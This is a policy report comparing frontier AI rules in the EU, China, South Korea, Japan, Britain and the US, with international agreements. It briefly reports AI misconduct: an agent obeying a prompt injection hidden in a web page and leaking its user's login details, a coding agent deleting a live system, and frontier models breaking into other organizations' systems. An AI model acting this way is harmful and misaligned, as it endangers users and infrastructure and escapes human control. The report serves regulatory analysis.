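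The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious property damage therefore counts even if nobody is injured, whereas SB 53 counts it only above $1 billion.

### The Code of Practice

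The four duties on systemic risk take up only a few lines in the Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out steps a company can follow to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, then assesses the model throughout its life. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the central rule, under which signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. This rule resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, except that the developer proposes the standard. The developer also sends a report on each model to the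 AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or test other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary with the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting the theft of model weights only if someone is hurt.

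Some steps are still vague. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, overseeing the whole process, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) aims to explain these responsibilities and provides a detailed checklist. It appeared in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code.

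*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta can legally refuse to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while companies that refuse can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Signing is not a full defense, since the European Union states in the preamble to the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory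 complies. The main benefit of signing is therefore less scrutiny, which matters little unless the AI Office has the staff to scrutinize companies that refuse.

### The timetable before and after the Omnibus

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2, 2025 | No change |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
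| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| The same duties for models already on the market by August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | No change |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market; no change for new ones |
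| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay did not change the dates for the duties on frontier models, so it did not directly weaken the rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It mostly affects companies that build AI into hiring tools, credit scoring and machinery. For eight months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, those companies did not know whether to prepare for the August 2026 deadline. Companies that had paid to be ready on time gained little over those that had waited and saved money.

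### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Under European product law, a regulation sets a general requirement, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and private standards bodies write the technical details. A company that follows the official standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, a company has to guess how accurate a hiring tool, for example, must be, and it finds out whether the regulator agrees only after the tool is on sale.

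The Commission had asked for the AI standards by April 2025. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that they were still unfinished in May 2026 and had been delayed to late 2026. Under the original compliance timetable, companies would have had to follow the rules before the standards meant to explain them were ready.

National governments were late too. Each had to appoint the authorities that supervise high-risk systems and name a single point of contact by August 2, 2025. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Companies in the other 19 might not have known whom to ask about the rules.

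Industry pressure also played a part. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026), says that companies asked for more time and that lawmakers faced growing pressure to help European firms compete in AI. The late standards and missing authorities would probably have justified a delay on their own, but industry pressure better explains some of the other changes. For example, companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The change is unrelated to the late standards, and the European Union justifies it by the burden on smaller companies.

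### Was the delay a rescue or a missed chance?

Supporters can argue that the high-risk rules would have been unworkable in August 2026. Honest companies would have spent heavily on guessing what the rules required, and most governments could not have checked the results or treated companies consistently. A law that everyone breaks because nobody can tell how to obey it also loses authority, and that could have damaged the parts that do work. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, says that they did not roll back anything already in force. That is nearly right, but the duty on staff training, which had applied since February 2025, is an exception.

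Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the delay mostly bought the EU time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati object instead that some of the Act's requirements do not suit autonomous agents. Both problems will remain in December 2027 unless someone fixes them first.

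The supporters are right that enforcing the rules in August 2026, without standards or regulators, would have achieved very little. But the extra time is useful only if the standards arrive and are good. The Commission originally wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of the standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead. This makes planning easier, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in late 2027.

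The Omnibus changed how the Act works in two opposing ways. The new ban on sexual images covers apps made to produce them, as well as any image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and whose provider has not taken reasonable precautions. This is a sensible way to regulate a general-purpose tool, because it depends on what the tool can do and how well the provider has safeguarded it. For AI in regulated products, however, the Omnibus made the provider's stated intention more important. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Relying on stated intention was also a weakness of the 2021 draft.

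### Powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and penalize providers of general-purpose models. Christoph describes three powers of increasing severity. First, the AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the provider's interface or the source code. Finally, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider commits to a satisfactory remedy during talks, the Commission can make the commitment binding and close the matter.

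Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the limit for every large developer. For Google's owner, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can also be fined merely for refusing to provide information. The power to withdraw a model may matter more than any fine, because a developer shut out of the European market would lose revenue for as long as the order lasted.

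The AI Office would rather not begin with penalties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice. The office had already been holding these private discussions with developers for a year, and the document says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

Even so, it used its formal powers within weeks. It sent providers its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission asked how developers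 prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. The requests followed several incidents in which frontier models broke into other organizations' systems.

The Commission did not send these questions to every developer of an advanced model, because it was already in close contact with some of them. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can make a second request and then impose a fine.

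### Thirty-six people and the size of the task

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the AI Office.

About 65 models may have passed the Act's compute threshold by December 2026, if published counts and forecasts are roughly right. The unit has 36 people, or about one for every two models. The Commission lists five broad kinds of systemic risk, each requiring different expertise, and an even split would leave about seven people for each. One of METR's measurements takes one to two weeks of work or more per model, and METR, unlike the unit, does not have to cover biology, manipulation or copyright.

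The AI Office doesn't have to repeat every test, since developers must do most of the testing themselves. It can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems the best use of a small team, which could closely examine perhaps a handful of models each year. Smaller developers and models below the threshold would then receive very little attention.

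The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Union says in the preamble that the office should have adequate resources, but leaves its funding to the ordinary budget process. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget, and Forkast reports that the office is recruiting 40 contract staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

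Political pressure from the United States can limit enforcement, as staff numbers do. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Almost every developer that the AI Office might fine is American, so officials may prefer private talks even when the evidence would support a penalty.

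### Autonomous agents

An agent that writes and runs code counts as high-risk under the Act only if someone uses it for one of the listed purposes or as a safety component. The developer of the underlying model must deal with the model's systemic risks, but the company that turns that model into an agent has far fewer duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati find that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice, even where the high-risk rules apply.

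The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that there is a correct answer. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and the risk of fraud, and reasonable people would disagree about the right result. The Act's list of cyberattacks that providers must guard against is also too narrow. It includes corrupted training data, but not instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads and obeys. In one incident, an agent followed such instructions and sent its user's login details to the attacker.

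Human oversight is even harder. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but an agent may act before a supervisor can stop it, and some of its actions cannot be undone. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that providers need automatic logs and alarms as well as an attentive person.

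*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that if a high-risk agent's behavior gradually changes in ways nobody can trace, its provider cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, because the checks done before sale no longer reflect the system in use. The paper advises providers to start with a complete list of what the agent can do, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects. Such a list would be useful to any company that runs agents, whatever the law requires.

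The delay could help if the standards bodies use it to write rules for agents. Guidance from the AI Office would be quicker for the most capable models, and more urgent because the duties for those models already apply.

### Models used only inside a company

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not expressly cover the internal use of frontier models, and Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the Act applies to models used this way. The answer depends on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model plus the software that lets people use it. The Act applies to a system when a company sells it or puts it into service, including for the company's own use in the EU. But it applies to a general-purpose model only when the company places it on the market, and the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026),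 a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that this is a structural loophole and that European lawmakers had a finished, unchanging model in mind.

Pistillo's best argument for coverage is that developers rarely use a model on its own and instead build it into a system, such as a coding agent or research assistant. According to the Act's preamble, a model that a company builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

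That argument is plausible, but a developer could challenge it on several grounds. The preamble exempts purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that this exemption covers an AI that designs better AI. If all the work takes place in California, it may not count as use in the EU, although Pistillo suggests that sending the results to European staff could be enough to count.

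If a developer releases a model in Europe, its duty to manage the model's risks also covers the period before release. The uncertainty is greatest for a model that a company never releases. Such a model may well be the company's best. According to a METR report from early 2026, cited by Pistillo, internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

### Models and systems already on the market

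Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The delay may not matter much for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer will probably have replaced it by then, but published weights last longer. Meta's Llama 3.1, which is well above the threshold, has been available for download since July 2024, and the AI Office cannot retrieve the existing copies.

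The exemption for older high-risk systems is more generous. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the high-risk rules begin can keep selling identical units without meeting those rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. By moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027, the Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to qualify. A company that sells a hiring tool built on a 2027 model would have a legal reason to keep that model, because replacing it with a safer one might count as a significant change and bring the tool under the Act.

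## China, Britain, South Korea and Japan, and the lack of an international rule

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. South Korea has had a law covering frontier models since January 2026. Japan's AI law carries no penalties, and Britain has no law on frontier AI. No international agreement requires developers in these countries to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it.

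### China's rules on content

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company that launches such a service has ten working days to tell the CAC what type of algorithm it uses and for what purpose, and to submit a self-assessment.

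Interim measures that took effect on August 15, 2023, extended this approach to generative AI. Providers must use lawful training data, uphold "core socialist values", and keep their models from producing material such as incitement to overthrow the state. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, adjust the model and report the matter. A service that can influence public opinion also needs a security assessment, and in practice the authorities test a chatbot before it can launch. This pre-launch review is closer to licensing than anything in Europe or the United States.

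A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, leaked trade secrets and inaccurate answers. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must answer at least 90% of a random sample acceptably and refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. Biological weapons, malware and self-copying models appear only in a general note about long-term risks. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata.

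These triggers suit a government worried about content and social stability. But a model that only a few hundred engineers use can't sway public opinion, however good it is at hacking. The 2023 measures also exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal deployment. The CAC can order corrections or suspend a service, and older cybersecurity and data laws allow fines. Victims can sue, but *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court requires proof of fault when the AI is software rather than something like a robot. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the developer's duty of care.

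### Loss of control enters Chinese policy

Chinese officials have written about more extreme dangers for some time. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 included the risk that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that call for developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. A duty to improve is hard to enforce because it sets no level that a developer must reach.

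On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's national planning agency, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng (2026) reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*. Developers and operators would have to disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under looser rules. The government would review the rules regularly and revise outdated clauses, which addresses the pacing problem more directly than most Western statutes do.

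So far this is only a promise, and China has made it before. 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported the same agency's pledge to speed up an AI law on July 31, and the cabinet put such a law on its legislative plan in 2023. If standards for the whole life cycle become mandatory, they could cover training and internal deployment, which the 2023 measures leave out.

Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the byline 青原 (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk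 to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. The essay suggests that officials can now discuss these risks, but it is weaker evidence of what developers will have to do.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the American state laws, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but a model must also be state of the art and capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the developer of such a model must manage risks throughout the model's life, with quarterly assessments by a group independent of its development and business teams. The developer must also monitor for safety incidents, including loss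 of control, and report them to the science ministry within 24 hours. Much of this detail comes from a decree and guidelines that Eichen describes as interpretive rather than legally binding.

The duties are broader than California's, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, one-fiftieth of the maximum under SB 53. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the only three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to comply.

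Even that may not happen soon, because the ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen says the ministry can still issue corrective orders in the meantime, but the Korean law firm Shin & Kim says those orders are deferred too. If the firm is right, the safety duties will have almost no force in their first year.

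Korean legislators already want changes. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which could cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold. Another would make companies set the limits of an agent's authority in advance. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won sees another gap in the procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI causes harm by acting on its own. Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, reports that the government added national ethics principles in August, but they have no legal force.

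### Japan and Britain

Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI mostly concerns research, skills and government planning. It requires companies to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights, and then give the companies guidance or advice. It can't use this law to make a developer test a frontier model or withdraw one. Japan chose this approach to encourage investment. Its ordinary criminal, copyright and privacy laws still apply.

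Britain has more expertise than Japan but hardly more legal power over frontier models. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, but developers give it access voluntarily. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but has not enacted any. British regulators have strong powers in related areas. The privacy regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and the online safety regulator up to 10%, but neither can order a developer to show that its model won't help someone make a weapon.

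The British arrangement has worked partly because developers find the institute's tests useful. Technical staff can also adapt a test much faster than Parliament can amend a statute. But a developer can refuse access to the model the institute most needs to see, and if a test reveals a problem, the institute can only give advice.

### What international agreements require

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
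|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it, once five have done so, including three Council of Europe members | Assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summit declarations (2023–2025) | Nobody | Cooperation on research, testing and shared principles |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Nobody; 16 companies signed at first | Publish a safety framework, and hold back a model if its risks stay intolerable |
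| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI (2024) | Nobody | Safe AI and help for developing countries |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (created in 2025) | Nobody | The panel summarizes evidence, and governments discuss it |

Only the Council of Europe convention creates legal duties, and those fall on governments, which may choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It excludes national defense and lets governments exempt national security work. It also largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, so a government could comply fully without ever examining an internal model. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU have signed, but signing alone does not bind them to these duties. China and South Korea did not take part in the negotiations.

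China prefers the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began work in Shanghai in 2026. The *Qiushi* essay concedes that UN bodies struggle to coordinate the many separate forums and that global standards can take years to negotiate. It says that firms in dozens of countries suffered from the same flaw in open models in 2026 while governments followed conflicting rules on reporting it. But it insists that each country may govern AI in its own way, and suggests starting with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Starting there may build trust, but it would leave the most dangerous abilities until last.

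Technical standards are further along. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) mentions a joint guideline on risks such as deepfakes and "poisoned" models. Companies follow international standards voluntarily unless a law or contract refers to them. Scientists also cooperate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a May meeting that year, lists contributors from Fudan University, Huawei and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Work like this could provide tests for a future treaty, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

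### Would a binding rule only help rivals?

The best argument against national rules is that a country that adopts them slows its own developers for a benefit that all countries share. If one government delays its developers for a year and a rival does not, the rival's developers build the dangerous model anyway, so the first country gets little extra safety and loses influence over how others use the technology. Each government may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Politicians in Washington often cite competition with China for this reason.

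The race is close, which supports this argument. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth among 189 models in tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (周, 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*). If the United States paused for a year, American companies could well lose their lead.

But most of these rules would delay developers by much less than a year. A country with a six-month lead would still be ahead if it required three weeks of testing before release. Some rules even help a country compete, such as a duty to protect model weights from foreign spies. An AI that escapes its developer's control is also likely to do some of its first damage at home, so the country that makes the rules would get some benefits that others don't. China's record also weakens the argument, since its developers caught up while they needed official approval to launch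 a chatbot. They might have moved faster without that requirement, and testing for political content is different from testing for bioweapons, but the licensing system didn't stop them from competing.

Rules can also spread through market access, because a company that wants a country's customers has to accept its laws. After Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check, and the service returned within about a month. Some of those changes applied only in Italy or Europe. A company can't limit a safety test to one region, because the same model usually serves every country. The AI Act already applies to American developers that sell in Europe, and South Korea's act covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. But a developer can avoid such laws by staying out of the market, and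 the laws do little to regulate a model that it never sells.

The other route is mutual interest. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points to the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. It describes a "small but genuine possibility" of cooperation to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, an outcome neither government wants. ifeng reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After meeting Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

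Each government also sees the other's models as a threat. The Straits Times reports that China's state security minister named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as dangers to Chinese infrastructure. This fear could lead to an agreement or to a faster race. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues for taking Anthropic's warnings seriously without using them to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry. So far, mutual interest has been strong enough to produce talks but has not led to obligations for any developer. Competition gives a country good reason not to pause alone for long, but little reason to reject testing, security and incident reporting, which it can adopt alone without falling too far behind.

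### Published weights cross borders

Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are open models, meaning their developers have published the weights. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to research cited by ifeng. People have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

A country can forbid its own companies to publish weights, but it has no authority over foreign companies that publish theirs abroad. Once people have copies, they can remove the safeguards through further training. The Chinese measures govern a chatbot that Moonshot offers to the public in China, but not what someone in Brazil does with Moonshot's weights.

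A compute threshold may miss these models anyway. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. By the usual formula, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the Korean and American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, so Kimi K3, one of the world's best models, may well be exempt.

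Open models have safety benefits. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company used an open Chinese model to analyze the attack because more restricted American models were less useful. Outside researchers can also test an open model without the developer's permission, which partly makes up for weak legal powers of inspection.

The size of the largest models leaves governments some control. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill about 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most individuals would have to rent that hardware, and a government could require cloud companies to identify customers or watch for attacks. But GLM-5.3 would fit on five of those processors, and a determined user could rent them in another country. A rule that applies before a model is published is therefore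 much more useful than one that applies afterwards, but it has to exist in every country where a developer can build such a model.

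## January 2025 to August 2026: Washington's retreat and voluntary testing

At the start of 2025 the United States had one federal reporting requirement for frontier developers, and President Trump abolished it on the first day of his second term. His administration then spent more than a year trying to stop the states from writing their own rules. It changed position in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. But the testing program that followed was voluntary, and the White House kept the terms secret.

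### The end of the 2023 reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of the largest models. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reports, stayed in place. But it requires nothing of AI developers until an official uses it to request information, and after January 20, 2025, no order required officials to do so. The department had proposed a permanent reporting regulation in September 2024 but never finished it. A final regulation would have stayed in force after the order was canceled, because an agency usually needs a formal process lasting months to repeal one.

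No American rule on frontier models replaced the duty until California's SB 53 took effect a year later, and reports under that law go to the state. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from late in the Biden administration that put model weights under export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department as saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". When the department wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had to look for another legal basis.

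### Attempts to stop state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate rejected it almost unanimously in July, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), and lawmakers later kept similar language out of the annual defense bill. If the moratorium had passed, California probably could not have enforced SB 53.

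Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passes one, it puts pressure on the states in several ways:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
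- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

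The order does not itself cancel any state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution gives presidents no power to do this by order, and that Congress has not granted it. Sehgal (2026) told Vermont's legislature in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that a federal regulation can override state law. The communications commission's standard could therefore have mattered most, but the agency would need authority from Congress to write one. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, thought the agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broadly overriding state laws and advised companies to keep complying with them.

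The attorney general set up the task force in January. The Justice Department's first case came in April, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. That argument would be of little use against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. Colorado had repealed its law by mid-July, but a new federal proposal still singled it out (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

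In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This position is hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier promise not to target state laws protecting consumers and children.

The threat to withhold money seems to have had little effect. An Associated Press report published in Newsday, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are* (2026), found no sign by mid-June that the White House had carried out the threat. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's audit bill, responded to the president's warning by saying that her state was "pretty independent."

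### One national rule or many state ones

The December order argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. A better argument for frontier models is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people in Ohio, who don't elect it. Federal agencies also hold much of the relevant knowledge about hacking and weapons, some of it classified. A serious federal law would probably be better than SB 53 for these reasons.

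The case against overriding state AI laws depends on whether Congress has a rule of its own. Without one, it would remove the only binding American rules written for catastrophic AI risk and replace them with nothing. Newsday reports that critics in both parties feared that blocking state laws would be a gift to the AI giants. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak for frontier AI laws, because the three existing ones are nearly identical and mostly spare small companies. It is stronger for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which differ more and affect small companies. Sehgal doubts that the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce bars these laws, since they don't seem to discriminate deliberately against out-of-state businesses.

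Congress could meet most of both sides' concerns by overriding state law only on subjects where a federal rule is already in effect. A House draft in June 2026 combined federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Leading members of both parties criticized the draft.

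### How Mythos changed the administration's position

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which appeared able to find security flaws in software used worldwide. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks. Anthropic restricted the model to a small group of partners, including technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organizations in June.

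Officials could understand this danger without a new theory of AI risk, because foreign hackers had been attacking banks and federal networks for decades. Defenders could also use the model to find and repair flaws before an attacker found them. The government therefore had its own reasons to want early access, which a warning about loss of control would not have given it.

In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, was in court with the company over a contract.

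### Executive Order 14409 and the abandoned draft

Trump was due to sign a testing order on May 21 but canceled the event hours beforehand, saying parts of the text could get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), without a ceremony on June 2.

Under the order, several agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen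 critical infrastructure.

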